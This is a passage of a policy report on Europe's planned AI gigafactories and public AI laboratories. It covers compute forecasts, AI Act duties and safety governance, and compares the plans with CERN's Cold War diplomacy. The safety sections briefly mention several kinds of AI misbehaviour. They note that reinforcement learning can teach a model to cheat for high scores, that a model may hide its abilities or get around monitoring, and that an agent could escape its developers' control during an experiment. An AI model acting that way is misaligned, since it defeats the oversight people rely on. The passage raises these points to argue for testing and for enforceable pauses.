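A large gigafactory whose operator signs in mid-2027 must open by the end of 2028, and it will probably not reach full size before 2029.

Other countries build faster. The Chinese company Envision finished the first 120 megawatts of a wind-powered AI campus in Inner Mongolia within a year, at about a fifth of the American cost, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis summarised in *China built an AI campus's first phase* (Linford, 2026). A medium gigafactory needs that much power only after its second phase.

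Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it stood at 80,000 H100-equivalents. A full-size large gigafactory built with B200s would therefore match the world's largest site of August 2024, but about five years later.

If the record kept doubling at that rate, the largest site would have about 17 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 and, at Colossus 2's energy efficiency, would need more than 14 gigawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same work, and growth may well slow before then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The world's total stock is growing faster, at about 3.3 times a year, according to *Global AI computing capacity is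 doubling every 7 months* (Emberson).

Even if no data center ever exceeded the size Colossus 2 is due to reach in early 2027, a large gigafactory would still open with about 2% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 25 times the minimum for a full-size large gigafactory.

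Linking the gigafactories is the most obvious way to catch up in size. All seven at full size could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days if they worked as one machine, more than GPT-6 Astra needed. American companies are also moving towards linked sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions. But Google controls all its own sites, whereas in Europe up to seven operators would have to install compatible chips and stop serving their other customers at the same time, and the tender gives them no reason to do so.

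The value of the gigafactories will depend on how far AI has advanced when they open. The last of the nine predictions in Benaich's report is "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If he is right, American companies will have built such systems before the gigafactories open. The sites would still be valuable for running these systems, because demand for inference would be enormous, but Europe would need the companies' permission to run them.

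Other forecasters don't expect AGI until the 2040s or later. If they are right, a European developer would have time to learn from several generations of models, and a site that opened in 2029 would not be too late. The site's first chips would be obsolete long before AGI arrived, so its lasting assets would be its grid connection and the people who had learned to run it.

### Chips, people and better methods

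The Centre for Future Generations argues for acting quickly on computing. It estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year, so a country that waits two years would pay about 12 times as much. More computing also allows more experiments, so a shortage of chips slows the search for better methods.

The opposing view is that followers can catch up cheaply. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the cost of running a model to get the same test score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which brings it to about a twelfth after a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. These are costs of using models, not of training them, but training now includes a lot of use because developers have models generate data and practise tasks.

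Some improvements need no training. Testers raised the score of GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 software problems by changing its tools, the information it received and the feedback on its attempts, but not its parameters. Good engineers can also get much more from the chips they have. EUROPA's team made each of JUPITER's chips about 14 times as productive.

If better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would need about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028. A large gigafactory could provide that in 90 days using only its initial chips. If a competent team had use of the whole site, Europe could have its own model with late-2026 capabilities by early 2029.

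The leading developers will use the same methods on far more chips, so this wouldn't bring Europe to the frontier. A model more than two years behind would probably handle most administrative work, and companies could keep running it even if they lost access to American models. But it would be a poor defence against attackers using the newest systems.

If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, computing can partly replace scarce researchers. That would make Europe's shortage of computing more serious and access to the best foreign models more valuable.

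Computing limits Europe more than talent does if the goal is to match the best American models, because talent is unlikely to make up for a machine 25 times smaller. The planned sites are large enough to train a good open model a year or two behind those. The main problem for that goal is that no European developer has both the budget for the experiments and a guaranteed right to use the chips. Governments could provide both to one or two teams at a much lower cost than building another Colossus.

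## Safety and trustworthiness duties in the European plans

A European laboratory that trained very capable models would also have to keep them safe. Almost every European plan promises "trustworthy" AI, but the term is broad. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements for it, from human oversight to environmental well-being. A project can focus on some of these, neglect the rest and still call its AI trustworthy.

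### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

When European planners call for safe or trustworthy AI, they sometimes mean that it complies with the law, such as the rules on personal data. Sometimes they mean that it is reliable, so that a hospital, for example, gets correct answers and its doctors can tell when the system might be wrong. Less often, they mean preventing severe harm from very capable systems. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or its developers might lose control of it and be unable to correct or stop it when it acts against their intentions.

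Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A model can meet every legal requirement and still cite court cases that don't exist. If a user wants to attack a power grid, a model that reliably does what it is asked is more dangerous than an unreliable one.

*Apply AI Strategy* (2026), a statement from the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, treats reliability and trustworthiness as strengths that could set Europe apart in a global race. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on severe harm, and names loss of control and AI-enabled cyber or biological attacks as threats to Europe. It leaves out the question of how to ensure "human-centric" AI.

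The European plans divide up roughly like this:

| Plan | Compliance with law | Reliability for users | Preventing severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's laboratory | A safety framework of the kind the AI Act's code of practice describes | Research on how models reason and why they make mistakes | Danger thresholds, security levels, restricted release |
| CLAIRE and CAIRNE | European values and rules | Human-centred AI | Public control of the laboratory |
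| EUROPA | Must comply with the AI Act | Must handle all 24 official languages | Must publish its weights, which could increase the risk |
| Gigafactories | AI Act, data protection and cybersecurity rules | Guardrail and audit tools | Screening of users, mainly to protect the EU's strategic interests |
| EFAI | No special duties in its stated purpose | "More reliable" models, in the 2025 announcement | No special duties in its stated purpose |

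### What the plans would require

CFG's plan has the most detailed safety provisions. Juijn and colleagues argued that making frontier AI safe was an unsolved scientific problem, and that the EU could not leave it to foreign companies or to regulation alone. CFG reserved a quarter of the budget for basic research on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But much of this research is about reliability. The laboratory could spend the whole quarter on reducing false answers, which customers would pay for anyway, and nothing on loss of control over AI.

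Before a programme began, the laboratory's leaders would assign it to one of two security levels. Work that might produce new methods of cyberattack, for example, would go in the upper level, where permanent teams would have very little contact with outsiders. Petropoulos and colleagues also wanted a Safety and Security Framework that added precautions as models passed thresholds set in advance. A model with enough knowledge of synthetic biology might need extra monitoring and better protection against theft. A separate plan would set out how the laboratory's governance should change when models passed these thresholds, perhaps through stricter vetting of staff, so that the laboratory would not have to invent new rules in a crisis.

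Enforcement is the weak point. Independent experts would audit the laboratory and publish some of their findings, but the board of government representatives would decide on major training projects and releases, with no formal outside oversight. The experts could object to a release that all the governments wanted, but they could not stop it.

CLAIRE, now CAIRNE, has long called for human-centred AI, which supports people instead of replacing them. This is a sensible goal for office or hospital software, but it gives little guidance on a model that could help to make a weapon. Hoos and Irgens proposed safeguards on who runs the laboratory, such as preventing companies and the Commission from controlling it, but these don't limit what it may build.

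EuroHPC uses "trustworthiness" mostly to mean legal compliance and information security. In April 2026 it opened a call to coordinate the AI factories and "promote trustworthiness and compliance" (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In the gigafactory tender, the measures it lists under trustworthiness include encryption, a plan for replacing codes that quantum computers could break, and secure areas for sensitive work. These measures protect users' data but do little to protect other people from what the users build.

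Public administrations and small companies will also get guardrails, which are filters that block unsafe requests or answers, and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. Bids are scored on trustworthiness, cybersecurity and user support under a single criterion, which is worth 15 of the 100 technical points, or 3% of the final score. None of the eight technical criteria is about testing models for dangerous abilities.

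Screening could become a useful safety measure because it covers every customer of a gigafactory, including the customers of an American cloud company that rents part of the site. At present it is mainly meant to protect the EU's security and autonomy, so a respectable European company would presumably pass, whatever model it planned to train.

EFAI's founders have so far said little about safety. The Élysée described the laboratory's purpose as keeping talent in Europe and producing breakthroughs based on open science. The 2025 announcement had been more specific about the kind of AI planned. The Centre for Future Generations quotes it as promising models that were "more reliable" and "more aligned with our values".

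Safety research would fit well with reinforcement learning and agents, two of EFAI's likely subjects. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn high scores by cheating, and an agent with access to a supercomputer can do more damage than a chatbot. The founders can still put safety duties in the statutes of the consortium they are setting up. They could draw on *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's November 2026 advice to the Commission on governing AI for safety, security and human agency.

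### How the AI Act would apply to a public laboratory

The AI Act covers public bodies as well as companies. A laboratory becomes a "provider", with legal duties, when it releases a general-purpose model in the EU under its own name, even for free. If a consortium releases the model, the coordinator is usually the provider under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, so Domyn would probably be responsible for EUROPA's model.

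The Act exempts models that a developer makes and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and most research on a model before its release. EFAI could rely on this as long as it only studied its models. But the founders also want it to produce start-ups, and a model used in a start-up's product is no longer solely for research. Publishing the weights would probably end the exemption too. EFAI might argue that a free release by a non-profit is not a commercial activity and so does not end the exemption, but this argument would be weak for a laboratory that gets most of its money from companies.

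The duties depend on how the laboratory uses the model and how much computing went into training it:

| Use of the model | Main duties on the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Only its own research | None under the rules for general-purpose models |
| Free, open release; 10²⁵ FLOP or less | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Closed or paid release; 10²⁵ FLOP or less | The same, plus technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model |
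| Any release; more than 10²⁵ FLOP | All of these, plus testing for severe risks, reducing them, reporting serious incidents and securing the model |

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The laboratory must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It may argue that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The Commission can also apply the heavier duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

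EUROPA's main training run would be well below the threshold. If training ran at 35% of peak performance, EFAI could reach it with about 8 million GPU-hours on chips like JUPITER's, which is one month of its planned computing time. A large gigafactory at full size could reach it in three and a half days, and the laboratory that CFG proposed could do so in about eight hours.

Publishing the weights saves the laboratory some paperwork for smaller models. For models above the threshold, it brings no exemption from the safety duties and makes them harder to carry out. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous use when it discovers one, but once the weights are public, anybody with a modest number of chips can train the safeguards away. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but nobody can delete the copies already downloaded. The laboratory therefore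 has to find and reduce nearly all the risks before publication.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026, so both will apply when EFAI opens. The voluntary code of practice that Mistral signed explains how developers can meet the duties. Its safety chapter covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software. The package left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

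The Act's largest gap for a research laboratory is the period before a model's release. An agent could escape its developers' control during an experiment, but the Act's safety duties might not apply if the laboratory never intended to release the model. A company must eventually comply with the Act for any model it sells access to, whereas a public laboratory could keep its riskiest models under the research exemption for years.

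### Would public ownership make AI safer?

Advocates of a public laboratory expect it to build safer AI than a company would. They reason that investors and rivals push companies to release models too early, while a public laboratory has no shareholders and can wait. They add that outsiders can examine its work and that it can reserve money for safety research that no customer would pay for.

Companies have developed safety rules despite commercial pressure, even though the Centre for Future Generations describes the choice facing the leading ones as "release or perish". In early 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues looked for examples on which to base their safety framework. They found the most advanced at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and thought it telling that these were still voluntary. A company can weaken a voluntary rule when a competitor gets ahead, so the case for public ownership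 depends on whether a public laboratory would be under less pressure to do the same.

A joint laboratory would have no share price to protect, but its governments would want it to catch up, as Macron's call to accelerate at the Paris summit suggested. SPRIND is paying for laboratories that can compete with the United States and China within a decade. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter to European leaders from entrepreneurs and scientists, lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as the first of its five priorities. A director whose funding ends after five years would find it hard to tell ministers that the laboratory's best model had to stay unreleased. NASA also had no shareholders in 1986, when its managers launched the space shuttle Challenger despite warnings from engineers at the company that built its boosters.

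EFAI's planned size makes this pressure less dangerous than it sounds. In a year, its large runs would probably use only about 3% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. A model that far behind would add little to the abilities attackers can already get elsewhere. The risk would grow if one of EFAI's new methods worked much better than expected, because developers would have less experience of how such systems fail.

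Open scrutiny is a better argument for a public project, and OpenEuroLLM's publication of Prelude 9B's training record shows how much such a project can reveal. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted whistleblower protection, public safety assessments and disclosure of models' capabilities, even during training. But scrutiny and secrecy both become more important as models become more dangerous. CFG's upper security level would hide the work that most needs outside review, unless independent inspectors had clearance to see it.

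A laboratory can be open without publishing a model's weights. Outside researchers can test the model, read its training records and inspect its internal workings at the laboratory without taking a copy. This is less convenient than a download, and fewer people would find faults, but the laboratory could still withdraw access. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge requires EUROPA to publish its weights, which nobody has yet been able to test. This is probably harmless for a model of EUROPA's size, but governments should not repeat the condition for a much larger one.

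A public laboratory can set money aside for safety. If EFAI adopted CFG's minimum share of a quarter, it would have about 25 million GPU-hours and €50 million a year for research on making AI reliable and safe. A programme of that size would be very large for a university, but a leading company could afford it. Its value would come from publishing work that competitors could use, including results that made a company's product look less safe.

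Public ownership also creates a problem that private developers don't have. The Commission backs EFAI, and its AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. If EFAI broke those duties, the Commission would have to punish a project it had helped to launch. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, and much of the cost would fall on research that governments and companies had just paid for.

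CFG's design would make the conflict worse by giving the Commission a tie-breaking vote on the laboratory's board. The United States once had a similar arrangement for nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. The AI Act does provide for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model but cannot act against the model itself.

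Public ownership therefore makes some precautions easier to take, especially publishing safety research and letting outsiders inspect, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for refusing unsafe work.

### What a binding safety mandate would contain

The founders would have to write the safety mandate into the laboratory's statutes, because a director under pressure could quietly change an internal policy. The mandate should name the harms it covers, including loss of control, and reserve computing time for research on them. A budget for "trustworthy AI" would be too easy to spend on reliability alone.

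The most useful single rule would close the research gap by committing EFAI to meet the AI Act's duties for every model it trains with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not it plans a release. EFAI would then test each model at intervals during training, and pause training if the model passed a danger threshold before the safeguards for that level were ready. The tests should check whether the model hides its abilities or tries to get around monitoring.

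Somebody outside the laboratory's management must be able to enforce the pause. A small safety board could have the power to stop a training run or a release. Governments could overrule it only by a large majority and would have to publish their reasons. Its members should not depend on the Commission or EFAI's company partners for their jobs. They would also need access to secret work.

EFAI's use of borrowed computers makes such a decision unusually practical to enforce. Staff at a centre such as Jülich can stop a job on their machine, and the states could make large allocations conditional on the safety board's approval. These controls would be harder to evade than a written promise, although EFAI could still rent chips elsewhere. But sharing machines makes it harder to prevent the theft of models. In May 2020 intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe, and several centres, including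 Jülich, took machines offline. EFAI would need a separate section of a machine, with far fewer users, for its most capable models.

The statutes could require outside testing before a release, including tests of versions with the safeguards removed by the testers. The laboratory would publish the weights if even those versions added little danger, and otherwise offer controlled access. Staff would need a protected way to report problems to the board, and the laboratory would disclose serious incidents once it was safe.

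EuroHPC could extend part of this to the gigafactories by using the second-phase contracts to require operators to report any customer's training run likely to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The operators already have to screen their customers, so this would add little work.

The mandate would not slow EFAI much, because EFAI could train at most about three models a year above the threshold with a quarter of its hours set aside for large runs.

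## Europe as host of a wider international AI project

All seven countries that founded EFAI belong to the EU, but a European laboratory could also include others. Europe could lead a group of friendly countries that share money, chips and researchers. Or it could try to host a neutral laboratory where rivals such as the United States and China work together. People who call for a "CERN for AI" often don't distinguish between the two, even though the first would have to exclude the rivals that the second is meant to bring together.

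### A club of friendly countries

The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint has the most detailed rules for a club of countries. Petropoulos and colleagues want the founders to be the countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. London, Zurich and Toronto are major centres of AI research, and the British and Canadian governments already run well-funded AI safety institutes. The United States is not among the proposed founders.

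The three outsiders would also provide about a quarter of the public funding if members paid in proportion to the size of their economies. For a laboratory costing €31.5 billion over three years, that would be up to €8 billion, including roughly €2.6 billion from Canada. Petropoulos and colleagues cite Canada's contribution to Horizon Europe as a precedent, but that was only €99.3 million. Canada has since made about €1 billion available for Cohere, which shows that it is willing to spend heavily on AI, at least on Canadian companies.

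A country wanting to join later would negotiate mainly through one existing member, its "champion". Changes to the admission policy might need large majorities of both the full members and the founders. This would protect the laboratory's original purpose, but it could also let a few founders keep out a country that everyone else wanted.

The laboratory could suspend a member's votes or limit its access to sensitive work. It could expel a member for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission, but expulsion would not recover what the member's researchers had already learned. Choosing whom to admit to sensitive work therefore matters more than the power to remove them.

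The gigafactory tender is open to companies from far more countries. EuroHPC JU lists 64 countries and territories whose companies may join, 37 of them outside the EU, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt. China and Russia are not on the list. A country can qualify by belonging to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, or by taking part in certain EU programmes. It can also qualify through a cooperation agreement such as Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, even though the gigafactory project is meant to serve European sovereignty.

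These companies are suppliers and investors, and their governments gain no membership through them. A Canadian company can own part of a gigafactory consortium, but Canada has no vote on which consortium wins. EuroHPC JU also states that access to this tender sets no precedent for later ones.

So far, middle powers have mostly cooperated on AI in small groups. Canada and Germany have their Sovereign Technology Alliance, and the company that Tan and colleagues proposed would add Japan and South Korea. Two governments can agree quickly, but they can't raise as much money as thirty governments could. None of these efforts has produced a shared laboratory.

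Even friendly countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland, may not be able to join the planned CERN for AI. In 2025 a Commission spokeswoman said the project was normally meant for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The Swiss communications ministry said it was not in concrete talks about joining or hosting the project. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared that the EU might exclude Switzerland on security grounds, as it already does with some strategic projects.

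That has not happened. Switzerland has an AI factory antenna, its universities belong to ELAI and its companies are on the gigafactory list, but it has no seat at EFAI. Switzerland, Britain and Canada could join EFAI's planned consortium without a new treaty, but they would have less say there than under CFG's plan.

### How CERN worked with the Soviet bloc

CERN, the usual evidence that Europe can bring rivals together, was less neutral than its reputation suggests. Hoos and Irgens point out that its founders pooled their resources because none of them could compete alone with the United States or the Soviet Union in physics.

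CERN's founders chose a site in neutral Switzerland. They also left the word "Europe" out of the membership rules, according to Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*. Yugoslavia, a socialist country outside the Soviet bloc, was a founding member. But when a Soviet delegation asked informally about joining in 1955, CERN turned it down. Soviet officials, for their part, suspected that Washington was behind CERN and thought that even a paying member from the communist bloc might lose access in a crisis. In 1956 the Soviet Union and ten other socialist states, including China, founded their own joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

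Soviet scientists therefore came to CERN as visitors. According to CERN's archives, its member states approved exchanges with Dubna in December 1959, provided they were reciprocal. The first three physicists arrived in July 1960 and stayed for six months.

The cooperation grew much larger in 1967, when the Soviet Union was finishing an accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, that would reach nearly three times the energy of CERN's best machine. CERN provided equipment for extracting and sorting the particles, and in return its physicists could use the most powerful accelerator in the world. CERN Courier's *The seeds of East-West collaboration* (1999) credits this agreement with opening the way to wider scientific cooperation between East and West.

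Western export controls might have stopped the equipment from reaching Serpukhov, but Swiss officials interpreted them generously. For an earlier shipment to Dubna, CERN had obtained a licence by showing that foreign parts made up only a small share of the equipment's value. European governments approved the parts for Serpukhov, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar items, which the Soviet laboratory had to replace. *Investigating CERN’s Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War* describes a serious dispute between the British and American governments, also involving the CIA, over British computers for the project.

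An AI laboratory would have much less of this flexibility. American chips account for about 41% of the budget that Juijn and colleagues drew up, not counting the connections between the chips, so nobody could call the foreign parts a small share. The laboratory could not train a large model without these chips, whereas the Soviet physicists could manage without one American laser. Washington could allow the sale of the chips on condition that no Chinese scientist used them.

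### The break with Russia

CERN continued its exchanges with the Soviet Union after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, but it ended its cooperation with Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and decided that June to end cooperation altogether. CERN let its agreement with Belarus expire on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November, as it announced.

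About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. About 350 had to leave when cooperation ended, according to the Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes*. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reported that scientists who already held CERN passes in 2022 could keep working there until the Russian agreement expired. CERN kept its separate agreement with Dubna but cancelled their joint conferences and barred each institute's scientists from the other's committees.

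Ukraine was an associate member of CERN, which Czechoslovakia had not been. The decision was also up to the member states, regardless of the host country's tradition of neutrality. Chatham House, a British research institute, cites the suspension as evidence that CERN's structure protects it against the actions of individual states. A group of member states needs that protection, but it would make China wary of a European laboratory, because China would have to assume that attacking Taiwan would end its access.

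It took more than two and a half years for the Russian scientists to leave. Governments could tolerate that in particle physics, which has few direct military uses. They probably would not let a hostile country's researchers stay that long in a laboratory working on cyberattacks or autonomous agents.

### Geneva's plans for AI

Geneva has been part of the discussion from the start. According to GCSP, a security policy centre in the city, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI at a summit there in 2017, a year before the ELLIS letter.

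Switzerland's nearest equivalent is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which began work in 2024. According to LUMI, its founders include the Swiss foreign ministry, the two federal institutes of technology, ELLIS, Data Science Africa and CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts the LUMI supercomputer. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* describes ICAIN as a decentralised network that pools computing, data and experts for work on subjects such as health, farming and humanitarian aid. One project uses a Swiss language model to develop AI for Southeast Asia.

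ICAIN could do a lot for researchers who have few chips of their own. But it does not test whether Switzerland can bring rivals together, because its founders do not include the American or Chinese government or any leading developer from either country.

Switzerland will also host the next international AI summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, in charge of preparing it, with an estimated budget of 6 million Swiss francs for the main event (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). Gianotti led CERN while it worked with Russia and through its later break with the country, experience that is relevant to any proposal for a permanently neutral laboratory.

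The Swiss government wants the summit to produce lasting partnerships and initiatives, but has not announced a laboratory. People consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) were frustrated with summits that end in declarations. They asked for practical results, including pilot projects and "multilingual and sovereign AI infrastructure". Countries that want sovereign infrastructure may prefer help with their own computers over a share in somebody else's laboratory.

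Geneva can bring governments together. In July 2026 the first Global Dialogue on AI governance drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries to the city, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke there on behalf of about forty countries that want AI to be firmly based on human rights, so Switzerland takes sides on how governments should use AI. Rivals can accept this more easily from the host of a two-day meeting than from the host of a laboratory that holds their models.

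### Whether Europe could act as a broker

According to Chatham House, an international laboratory for AI safety would need its own computing power, direct funding from governments, and a treaty giving it legal immunities like CERN's. Its researchers would also need access to the leading companies' models and training data, so that they could compare models in ways that no single company can. Chatham House does not propose a site. It doubts that companies would share enough unless the law required it, and names the rivalry between the United States and China as another obstacle.

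Europe would have advantages as the host. It has run CERN for more than 70 years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is in Vienna. European officials are also gaining experience in judging safety tests under the AI Act. Because no European company is close to the frontier, American and Chinese developers have less reason to fear that the host wants their secrets for a leading competitor.

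But Europe is trying to produce such a competitor. If EFAI ran the neutral laboratory, visitors would wonder whether their ideas might reach its start-ups or its partner AMD. The laboratory would have to be separate from EFAI, with its own staff and machines. A joint undertaking, the legal form CFG prefers, would also be unsuitable because it is an EU body and has to apply EU sanctions. A treaty organisation with members on several continents would be more independent, though slower to set up.

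Europe's strongest bargaining asset is ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Neither the United States nor China can replace these machines soon. But the Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, so China has little reason to regard Europe as neutral. Threatening the United States would be risky because ASML's machines contain American parts, and withholding the machines from the factories that make NVIDIA's chips would eventually hurt Europe's own chip supply. ASML is more useful to a club, which could offer reliable deliveries of machines in return for a reliable supply of chips.

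In physics, Europe had a machine that others wanted to use. The US Congress stopped funding a giant American collider in 1993, and in 2024 the American government signed a statement of intent with CERN about the laboratory's next collider. An American advisory panel had recommended backing either that project or a Japanese one, Swissinfo reported. In AI, neither the United States nor Chinese developers would come to Europe for computing power. The United States already has the biggest machines, and Chinese developers have better open models than Europe's.

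They might come for inspection, which requires much less of it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research, so governments should first agree on a treaty with red lines for AI and then create a body like the IAEA to check compliance. Such a body would need trusted inspectors, secure equipment and a legal right of access, but no frontier model of its own. Vienna or Geneva would be a sensible home for it. However, Washington and Beijing would have to reach an agreement first, which Europe can't do for them. Critics could also fairly reply that inspectors need research to know what to look for.

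Europe could begin with an exchange more like CERN's in 1960. A few American and Chinese researchers could spend six months in Geneva developing tests for dangerous behaviour, using open models that anyone can already download. They would not have to reveal any company's secrets, and a small part of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer would provide enough computing power. The US government might still object to Chinese researchers using Alps's American chips, but it would have less reason to, because the models are public and the work is on safety. The Swiss government could propose the exchange at the summit in June.
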